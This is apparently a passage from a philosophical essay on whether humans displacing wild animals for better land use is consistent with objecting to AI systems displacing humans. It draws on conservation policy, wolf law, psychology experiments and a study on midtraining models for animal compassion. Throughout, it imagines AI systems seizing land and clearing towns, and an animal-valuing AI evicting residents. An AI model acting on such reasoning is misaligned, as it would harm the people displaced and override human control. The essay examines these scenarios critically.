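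The location of reserves is less encouraging. One participant in the forum discussion imagines an AI reminding humans that they set aside only "occasional low-value fragments" for parks. This is exaggerated but partly true. In 2009, Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries and found that, in most of them, protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. People have mostly protected the land they had least use for. Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System, but AI systems would start out on it, with the factories and power stations already built. In the early years, it might be more useful to them than most reserves are to people.

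Reserves also depend on the goodwill of the people who set them up. Governments can shrink them or open them to mining without the animals having any say, much as American regulators withdrew a habitat protection in 2026. Humans who kept Earth only because AI systems cared slightly about them would be just as exposed if the systems changed their minds.

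## Changing how humans treat wild animals instead

Someone who agrees that draining the marsh and clearing the houses are alike could conclude that humans should stop draining marshes. The mildest version of this reform would end needless habitat conversion, such as clearing a forest and leaving the land idle. A stronger version would end all new conversion but let people keep the land they already use. The strongest would also return some of that land to wild animals.

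Governments have already promised weak forms of all three. Nearly every country adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in 2022. Its targets for 2030 are to cut subsidies that harm nature by at least 500 billion dollars a year, bring the loss of the most important natural areas close to zero, and start restoring 30 percent of degraded ecosystems.

### Ending needless conversion

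Only about half of the land that agriculture deforests in the tropics soon becomes productive, so governments could prevent much of the clearing with little loss of food. They would mainly have to pay for enforcement and settle land ownership. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, according to Brazil's space research institute, while the country's soy and beef output grew. The government had used satellite monitoring, fines and new reserves, and soy traders had agreed not to buy from newly cleared land. After enforcement weakened, clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021.

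Governments also pay for some of the damage. At the UN biodiversity conference COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, they agreed on a plan that makes addressing harmful subsidies a priority. "We cannot protect nature while continuing to finance its destruction," said Astrid Schomaker, head of the Convention on Biological Diversity's secretariat, in the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

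The reform becomes much more demanding if beef counts as needless. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need 3.1 billion hectares less land for food, a reduction of 76 percent. Eating half as much meat, dairy and eggs would achieve about two-thirds of that reduction, provided people gave up the products with the highest emissions first. Most of the freed land would be pasture, and arable land would fall by only 19 percent. Many consumers would lose a food they enjoy, which is a small loss compared with a herder losing her only living.

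### Ending all new conversion

Cropland has grown by about 5 percent since 2001. If yields had risen by an extra quarter of a percent a year, farmers could have grown the same amount on the old fields. That seems achievable, since world cereal yields have roughly tripled since 1961. But most of the new cropland is in Africa, where yields are low and populations are growing, and a better harvest in Iowa doesn't feed a Zambian family that can't afford to buy it. Higher yields can also encourage farmers to clear forest, because they can make farming at its edge more profitable.

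A ban on converting more wild land would be hardest on the countries that have converted the least. England, which cleared most of its forests centuries ago, would keep its fields, while a country that still has its forests could not clear them. A fair ban would therefore require richer countries to pay poorer ones.

The best-known international target instead asks governments to protect 30 percent of the world's land and sea by 2030. In 2024 governments were about 12 percentage points short on land, an area about the size of Brazil and Australia combined, and about 22 points short at sea. A review for the Yerevan conference found the world off track on the framework's 23 targets, which include this one. In *COP17*, a statement for the group Campaign for Nature, O'Donnell (2026) was nonetheless cautiously optimistic because the number of national plans was growing.

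Money is a large part of the problem. A 2020 study led by Anthony Waldron put the cost of protecting 30 percent at between 103 and 178 billion dollars a year, when the world was spending about 24 billion. According to Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year*, support for protected and conserved areas fell from more than 1.2 billion dollars in 2023 to 1 billion in 2025. (This sum is so far below 24 billion that it presumably covers only aid from abroad.)

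Meeting the target wouldn't stop people from converting more wild land. Governments could reach 30 percent by protecting mountains and deserts that nobody wants to farm, while councils kept draining marshes in the other 70 percent.

### Wolves and the duty to restore

The legal philosopher Bertjan Wolthuis argues for the strongest reform in *A Wolf's Right to the Surface of the Earth* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He starts from Immanuel Kant's view that all humans, as inhabitants of the Earth, have an innate right to occupy space on its surface and move around on it. Each person's right limits everyone else's, so nobody may force another person off the spot where she stands. Wolthuis gives the same right to animals and plants because they too live on Earth by nature. It isn't a right to life, and a wolf that eats a deer doesn't violate it, since wolves don't try to rid the Earth of deer. Humans,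 however, have tried to eradicate wolves from whole regions and have taken more and more space from other species. Wolthuis concludes that humans committed a historical injustice and have a duty to make room again.

Wolthuis is responding to a change in European law. Europe has more than 20,000 wolves, about twice as many as a decade earlier. In *Who Answers the Cry of Wolf?*, Bateman calls this a remarkable success on such a crowded continent. The European Union cited harm to livestock when it asked for wolves to lose their strict protection under the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty. The treaty used to forbid killing wolves except under case-by-case exemptions, but now it only requires states to regulate killing so that populations stay out of danger (Trouwborst 2025). In May 2025, the European Parliament voted to relax EU law to match. Some members objected, including Jutta Paulus, who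 called the change populism that ignored scientific evidence (Greens/EFA, *While the right cries wolf, the Habitats Directive is safe for now*, 2025). Wolthuis would instead extend Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected habitats, and connect its parts with features such as wildlife bridges. He expects wolves with enough natural prey to leave sheep alone.

That expectation seems optimistic. Farmers would still need fences and dogs, because more habitat would probably mean more wolves, and an unguarded sheep is easier to catch than a deer even when deer are plentiful. The total losses are small, though. The European Commission estimated in 2023 that wolves kill at least 65,500 farm animals a year, or about three per wolf. The sheep they kill are well under a tenth of one percent of the EU's total. A single shepherd can still lose twenty sheep in one night, but governments can afford to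 compensate her.

Present human needs are a more serious objection, because people live on or farm much of the land that wolves and herons once used. Under Wolthuis's own premise that nobody may force a person off the space she occupies, the council can't demolish the six hundred houses to bring back the marsh. It would have to flood a pasture instead and pay the farmer. Since 2024, the EU has required its members to take restoration measures on at least a fifth of its land and sea by 2030. When the Commission proposed the law, it put the cost of restoring a range of habitats at about 154 billion euros and the benefits at about 1,860 billion. Those benefits go to people, so a government could support the law without believing it owed wolves anything.

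It's also unclear to whom the debt would be owed. The wolves that hunters shot and poisoned in the nineteenth century are dead, and restoring a valley does nothing for them. Most wolves alive today would never have been born if history had gone differently, so the persecution didn't make them worse off. Nor can wolves inherit claims as human families can. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that even claims between peoples can lapse when circumstances change. In his example, one group wrongfully takes over another's waterhole, and then a drought dries up the other waterholes. Everyone must now share the remaining water, so the intruders have become entitled to use it. The residents could similarly argue that they became entitled to the drained marsh because they now have nowhere else to live. But AI systems that cleared the houses could make the same argument once they depended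 on the site.

The duty is easier to defend if it rests on what living animals lack. Motorways and fences exclude a young wolf looking for territory today, whatever happened to her ancestors. Past wrongs would then help determine who should pay for a wildlife bridge. This version drops part of Wolthuis's argument, and it does more for animals short of habitat than for those already spreading without help.

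Wolthuis's argument also fits wolves better than herons, because humans set out to exterminate wolves, while the council had nothing against the herons. He could answer that the council still took space without letting the herons' right to space limit its own. But if plants also have a right to space, every farmer who weeds a field takes space from others too, and Wolthuis would have to explain why draining a marsh is worse than weeding.

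### What reform does to the consistency argument

A town that pays to restore a marsh for wild animals has answered the charge that it is hypocritical to object to displacement by AI. But restoring the marsh doesn't show that such displacement would be wrong, because it doesn't change the AI systems' reasons for or against clearing the town's houses.

Reform doesn't show that people have given up the better-use principle. Suppose the county bans drainage because tourists pay to watch herons. It has decided that the marsh is worth more wet than dry, and AI systems that could get still more value from it would have a case under the same reasoning. A ban on needless conversion has the same weakness, because it stops a speculator who leaves land idle but not AI systems that would put the site to very productive use.

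A ban on all new conversion would protect the residents if it applied to everyone, since it forbids taking occupied land however large the gain. But it would also let AI systems keep any land they had seized before the ban began, just as it lets humans keep their farms. A duty to restore land would require AI systems to return what they had seized, but it would also require the residents to restore land they had taken.

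In each case the protection comes from the reason for the reform, such as a belief that occupants have claims. A resident can appeal to that reason while her house still stands on the marsh.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

Some people hope that treating animals better would also lead AI systems to treat humans better. The statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in the 1960s that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, is said to have proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule". It is best known from a paraphrase in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had stated it. Seneca had given Roman slave owners almost the same advice in the first century.

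*The Chief Entities* (Good 1980), an essay on extraterrestrial life first published in 1969, discusses the same relationship without stating the rule. Good supposes that humans find robots living on the far side of the Moon and consider them a danger to human settlement there. He expects people would be tempted to destroy most of the robots and keep a few for research, and would feel less guilty if they believed the robots weren't conscious. He also suggests that far more advanced beings may be keeping Earth as part of a galactic zoo, and says humans shouldn't complain, since a preserve is better than a jungle.

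Used as a moral rule, Good's idea requires people to judge their conduct from the weaker side. The councillor must imagine AI systems weighing her home as she weighed the marsh, and reconsider the draining if she would object. No superior being has to exist for the rule to apply. The result depends on people's own wishes, though, so a councillor who would accept her own eviction could drain the marsh without breaking the rule. The rule also puts a human mind in the heron's place. The lawyer Andrew Haley avoided this problem in the 1950s with "metalaw", a set of principles for dealing with other kinds of intelligent being. Time magazine reported that he wanted humans to treat such beings as those beings wish to be treated. Applied to herons, that would mean providing shallow water and fish, but not the public hearing a person might want.

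The rule can also express a hope that superiors will treat humans well in return, which is much harder to support. Vinge called it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" but admitted that its payoff in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, is hard to state. Herons can't reward humans for sparing a marsh, and humans might have nothing to offer much stronger AI systems. Good thought that fear of retaliation would determine humanity's dealings with other beings more than ethics would, at least until humans matured. Neither herons nor humans could count on inspiring that fear.

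Whether the hope gives anyone a reason to act depends partly on how people should make decisions. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* contrasts causal decision theory, under which people should choose the act that will cause the best outcome, with evidential decision theory, under which they should choose the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Under causal decision theory, if restoring a marsh has no effect on what AI systems do, the hope is no reason to restore it. Vinge hints at an evidential argument when he writes that humans who managed to follow the rule would show something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. But they would add only one example, from a species whose motives evolved very differently from an AI system's. The hope is more reasonable where humans can influence the systems' motives, most directly through training.

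### Training AI models to consider animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a language model can learn compassion for animals from documents. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and instruction-tuning, in which it learns to answer requests. They had another model write about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, in which caring about animals' welfare leads to better results. Many included the claim that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. None included instructions to care about animals. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

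They then tested both models on 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife management and town planning. A third model graded the answers, for example on whether they considered the animals' interests and avoided prejudice against unfamiliar species. Finally, they trained both models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, to see whether the effect would last.

| Further unrelated training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
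|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples, far fewer than companies use. The comparison was also uneven, because the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and haven't yet checked the automatic grader against human experts.

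The most relevant result for the residents is that the models' concern for animals carried over to humans. The documents never mentioned humans, yet models trained on them showed more compassion towards people on a separate 15-question test than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after further instruction-tuning. Training on the animal documents didn't significantly change the models' scores for power-seeking or for accepting correction. It's encouraging that kindness to animals didn't come at the expense of kindness to humans, but the tests only measured what the models wrote. A model can write kindly about eviction and still be unwilling to give up a site.

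The documents' message is also a problem. They present concern for welfare as beneficial because it increases efficiency and innovation, and the test rewards models for suggesting less harmful options that cost little more. The marsh and the houses are hard cases because sparing the occupants means giving up a great deal. A model that had learned only that compassion gives the best results would have no reason to spare them where compassion plainly didn't.

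Researchers also disagree about what an AI should learn to value. According to *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, most people working on the question want to give future systems broad values and let them choose specific actions, but the line between the two is unclear. *Moral value for sentient animals alas not yet* argues against giving animals direct moral weight for now, because a workable system would need a very large number of carefully tuned adjustments. Under its proposal, animals would count only because humans care about them. This would help pandas more than frogs, and frogs would lose all protection if people stopped caring about them.

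Direct concern for animals could even put the residents at risk. An AI system that cared deeply about herons, and had no rule against forcing people from their homes, might clear the six hundred houses to bring back the marsh.

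## Which belief to give up when the two judgements conflict

Nozick warned that consistency arguments "do not say, once a conflict is shown, which view to change". A town that believes it may drain the herons' marshes, but that AI may not take its residents' houses, could resolve the conflict by giving up either belief. Similarly, someone who eats meat for pleasure but condemns a man who kills a cow because he enjoys swinging a bat may find no principle that separates the two cases. She could then give up meat or decide that what the man does is acceptable. Nozick believed that the extra pleasure Americans get from meat doesn't justify killing animals, but he gave this as his own view and didn't think the comparison proved it.

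Bernard Williams makes a similar point in *The Human Prejudice* about Nozick's story of superior visitors who might eat humans. He thinks the story is an objection to one argument for eating meat, not an argument for vegetarianism. The consistency argument is likewise an objection to defending the draining by appeal to better use, and it doesn't show that the draining was wrong.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

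The conflict involves three claims.

- **A:** Humans may displace wild animals to put land to better use.
- **B:** AI systems may not displace humans to put land to better use.
- **C:** No morally relevant difference separates the two cases.

Any two of these imply that the third is false. A councillor who accepts A and C must let the AI systems have her house, and a resident who accepts B and C must condemn the draining. Anyone who accepts A and B must reject C and explain how the two cases differ. The difference might be the higher moral status of persons, loyalty to one's own kind, or the distinction between harm as a side effect and harm as a means.

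Williams describes a similar dispute about abortion. Peter Singer and his "pro-life" opponents both argue that if abortion is acceptable, so is infanticide. The opponents are sure that infanticide is wrong, so they take this as an objection to abortion. Singer accepts abortion and takes it as encouragement to rethink infanticide. Williams rejects the link, because people can believe that an embryo isn't yet a human being. He recalls that the philosopher Jonathan Glover once enraged a pro-life advocate by remarking that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilized eggs. Someone who finds an equally convincing difference between the marsh and the houses can keep both A and B.

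Most people hold such claims with less than complete certainty. Suppose a resident's confidence is 0.9 in A, 0.85 in B and 0.8 in C, where 1 would be certainty. These figures add up to 2.55. The sum of her three probabilities is also the number of true claims she should expect on average, and at most two of the claims can be true. Coherent confidence must therefore satisfy this condition:

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ 2

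She has to give up at least 0.55 in total, but the condition doesn't determine where.

| How she revises | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 2.55 |
| Lowers only A | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Lowers only B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Lowers only C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Rules out impossible combinations | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.87 |

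The last row assumes that her three original opinions were independent. She then rules out the combination in which all three claims are true. She also rules out the one in which C is true and both A and B are false, because if the cases are alike, either both displacements are permissible or neither is. When she rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, C falls the most because she was least sure of it. This is a reasonable way to revise her confidence in the three claims, but the result depends on her starting figures. If she was confident in C only because she had never looked for a difference, 0.8 was too high.

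She can also replace a claim with a narrower one. For example, she might give up A but still believe that humans may displace animals when families have nowhere else to live.

### Keeping the firmest judgement

People can choose by keeping the judgement they are surest of and revising the others to fit. The resident in the example was surest of A, but many people would be surest of B, since it seems obvious to them that nobody may clear an inhabited street just to get more out of the site. They would give up A or C, whichever they found less convincing.

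Jeff McMahan, whom Kahane and Caviola quote, thinks common moral intuitions have "some presumptive authority" unless they come from a discrediting source, such as collective self-interest, refuted metaphysics or factual errors. A is open to doubt on all three grounds. People have defended it by citing a divine grant of the Earth, which a secular reader will reject, or by assuming that animals feel almost nothing, which is probably false of herons. B doesn't depend on either belief, though it too serves humans' collective interest.

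This method can go wrong because people can be very sure of something false. Many slaveholders had no doubt that they were entitled to own people. Certainty about B is also weak evidence for B, because people would feel just as certain if B had an exception for higher beings, as Nozick's hierarchy of beings showed.

### Keeping the best-supported principle

Another way to choose is to find the best-supported general principle and accept whatever it implies. A utilitarian who thinks land should go to whoever would produce the most welfare with it keeps A and C, at least where the gains are large, and gives up B. Someone who thinks all sentient occupants have a claim to their place gives up A. Someone who thinks only persons are protected by a side constraint against eviction gives up C.

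However, people judge principles partly by what those principles imply about particular cases. If clearing the houses seems plainly wrong, that counts against any principle that permits it. The philosopher John Rawls therefore thought people should adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. This is sensible advice, but careful people who start with different convictions can follow it and reach different conclusions.

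A utilitarian might try to keep B by adding a practical rule against eviction. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* argues that there are good practical reasons for strict moral rules, but that many of those reasons apply only in human society. If a council could evict anyone whose site had a better use, households would live in fear and stop repairing their homes. Herons don't worry about future evictions. This difference between the cases is real, and it doesn't assume that humans matter more.

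Nozick doubts that such reasons explain enough. He asks whether people forbid murder only to prevent worry, and how a utilitarian would explain what the potential victims are worried about. He suspects that if a utilitarian keeps adding to the theory, the additions may become the main theory. The practical rule would also not protect the residents from AI systems that could clear every town in one night, before anyone had time to be afraid.

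### Distrusting judgements that self-interest explains

A more suspicious method is to be less confident in any judgement that people would have a motive to accept even if it were false. Humans have a motive to believe A, which lets them keep their farms and towns, and B, which forbids AI systems to take them. They also have a motive to reject C, since that lets them keep both beliefs. Someone using this method should therefore keep C. But C implies only that the two displacements are both permissible or both wrong, so she still has to choose between A and B.

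B does somewhat better because people accept similar rules even when they lose by them. The family of eight would get more out of the widow's house, but even they would agree that they may not simply move in. People who believe A rarely lose anything by it. Still, the widow and the family are all human, so the example supports B only if her protection doesn't depend on what kind of being wants her house.

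A belief isn't false just because someone has a motive for holding it. A woman benefits from the belief that nobody may steal her car, and the belief is true. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams also warns that people who try to justify every aspect of humanity's hold on the world "before a higher court" will either deceive themselves into thinking they have succeeded or come to hate humanity because they always fail. His warning is a good reason not to discard a judgement merely because it favours humans, but it doesn't show which of those judgements are correct.

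### Experiments on humans and animals

Psychologists can test how firmly people hold certain judgements and what influences them, but they can't choose among the three claims for anyone. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies with 4,662 participants, mostly on whether people may harm a few individuals to save more of the same species. These studies produced the finding that people apply weaker side constraints to animals than to humans.

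In one study, 400 Americans rated actions from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). They gave an average of 5.03 to diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one zebra instead of five, and 4.19 when the victims were humans. Pushing one individual off a footbridge to stop the trolley averaged 3.95 for zebras and 2.86 for humans. Participants objected more to pushing than to diverting for both species, by about the same amount.

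In the vaccine experiment, participants required an average of 201 lives saved to justify the killing for humans and 51 for pigs. These averages exaggerate the difference between the species, since the medians were 100 and 50. The species differed more in how many participants ruled out the killing altogether.

Someone might approve of killing one to save five because they strongly want to save lives or because they have little reluctance to kill. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave 113 participants some dilemmas in which killing would reduce the number of deaths and others in which it would increase the number but bring the killer a selfish benefit, such as money. Someone who cares only about the number of lives approves of killing in the first kind of dilemma and rejects it in the second, while someone averse to killing rejects it in both. Only the aversion to killing differed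 significantly depending on whether the dilemmas involved pigs or humans.

Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 208 Oxford students were told about a planned project that would do painful experiments on 50 human infants, or on 50 young pigs, to help thousands of others of the same species. The project was fictional, but the students didn't know that. From their payment of three pounds, they gave an average of 52 pence to a campaign against the project when it involved infants and 21 pence when it involved pigs.

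Differences in mental capacity don't fully explain these results. In one study, researchers told 203 people that patients in a permanent vegetative state could no longer feel anything and that puppies could feel intense pleasure and pain. Participants still thought it worse to kill ten of these patients to save a hundred than to kill ten puppies to save a hundred. Another study, of 257 people, found that those who favoured humans more strongly also tended to have more racist attitudes (a correlation of 0.32) and more sexist ones (0.41). These correlations are moderate, and many people who put humans first aren't racists.

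Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do. Matti Wilks and colleagues, whose study Kahane and Caviola summarize, asked 249 children aged six to ten and 224 adults whom to save. Sixty-one percent of the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs, while 71 percent of the children would save the dogs. The children and adults rated the abilities of humans and dogs similarly, so beliefs about those abilities probably don't explain the difference. Older children may notice the conflict between caring about animals and eating them, and resolve it by caring less.

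### Experiments on superior beings and AI

A few experiments come closer to the AI case by asking about non-humans with minds as good as ours or better. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,217 participants in total, that asked whom a rescuer should save when only one individual could be helped. Some dilemmas involved chimpanzees whose mental abilities scientists had enhanced, in some cases beyond the human level. Others involved "Atlans", an invented alien species with abilities equal to those of humans. The table shows how 253 people answered about chimpanzees and 214 about Atlans.

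| Who chooses, and between whom | Save the human | No preference, or toss a coin | Save the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant: human or equally able chimpanzee | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Participant: human or more able chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Human rescuer: human or Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan rescuer: human or Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |

Many participants thus allowed aliens the same partiality they allowed humans, though not quite as readily. When a human rescuer had to choose between aliens of two different species, 95 percent said the rescuer should toss a coin. No human had anything at stake in that choice, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the answer. It suggests that many people treat equally able beings as equals, a view that would count as much against equally able AI systems displacing humans as against humans displacing them.

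When the chimpanzee was more able, 29 percent would save it first, which is less reassuring for the residents. When both individuals were human, 51 percent would first save the one with greater mental abilities. Some people therefore give priority to greater ability, although choosing whom to rescue is different from choosing whose home to take.

In another study, with 249 participants, 57 percent were willing to harm a monkey when that was the only way to help a human, but only 35 percent were willing to harm an Atlan with the same abilities. Participants rated the typical monkey and the typical Atlan as about equally intelligent and human-like, but they thought of the monkey much more as an animal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, but they regard this result as exploratory. If they are right, people may feel confident about A partly because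 herons belong to a category people are used to treating badly.

People also seem to undervalue AI. *Substratism*, which reports five studies with 2,129 participants, describes a bias against AI systems because they are made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. People give them little moral concern even when researchers describe them as indistinguishable from humans. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), 1,163 people rated how wrong it would be to harm various AI systems. A human-like body and social qualities, such as expressing emotion and cooperating, made the most difference. These findings suggest that people would resist a claim to land by AI systems partly because of what the systems were made of or looked like. But the experiments were about harm to AI, not harm by AI, and none tested B directly.

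### From bias to truth

Kahane and Caviola consider whether such findings could discredit the belief that humans matter more than animals. The boldest argument would run as follows.

1. The belief comes from a preference for one's own species, group self-interest, a liking for dominance, and discomfort about eating meat.
2. None of these is a reliable guide to what is morally true.
3. The belief therefore loses whatever support it had from seeming obvious.

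They consider the first step premature and too strong, because people also respond to mental abilities and the capacity to suffer, which may well matter morally. They conclude only that, without these biases, the moral gap between humans and animals would look much smaller. For someone who accepts this, losing the marsh matters more and A becomes less likely, at least when building brings little gain.

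The second step is a moral claim, so experiments can't establish it. A study can show that people are responding to species membership, but philosophers already disagreed about whether that is wrong. Williams would reject the claim, because he thinks being human is a legitimate reason for humans to favour someone.

Even a proven bias is only a reason to check a judgement again. A judge who dislikes a defendant may still convict the right man, and an appeal court that learns of the dislike should re-examine the evidence instead of assuming he is innocent. Similarly, someone who discovers that she believed A because it suited her should ask whether she can defend it on other grounds. She should apply the same test to B, and to any difference between the cases that she offers to justify keeping both beliefs. Kahane and Caviola cite research by François Jaquet suggesting that meat-eaters who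 hear ethical arguments for vegetarianism come to endorse a preference for humans more strongly than those who hear arguments about health. People whose beliefs are challenged in this way may therefore find a difference between the cases because they want to keep both beliefs.

She may have to act before she has finished checking. If her confidence matches the last row of the table, she thinks there is nearly a one in four chance that it is wrong for humans to displace animals for better use. If the next six hundred houses would fit on a disused factory site at little extra cost, that chance is a good reason to build there. AI systems with the same doubts would have a much stronger reason to leave the houses alone and build in a desert, because they would think it more likely than not that clearing the town was wrong.
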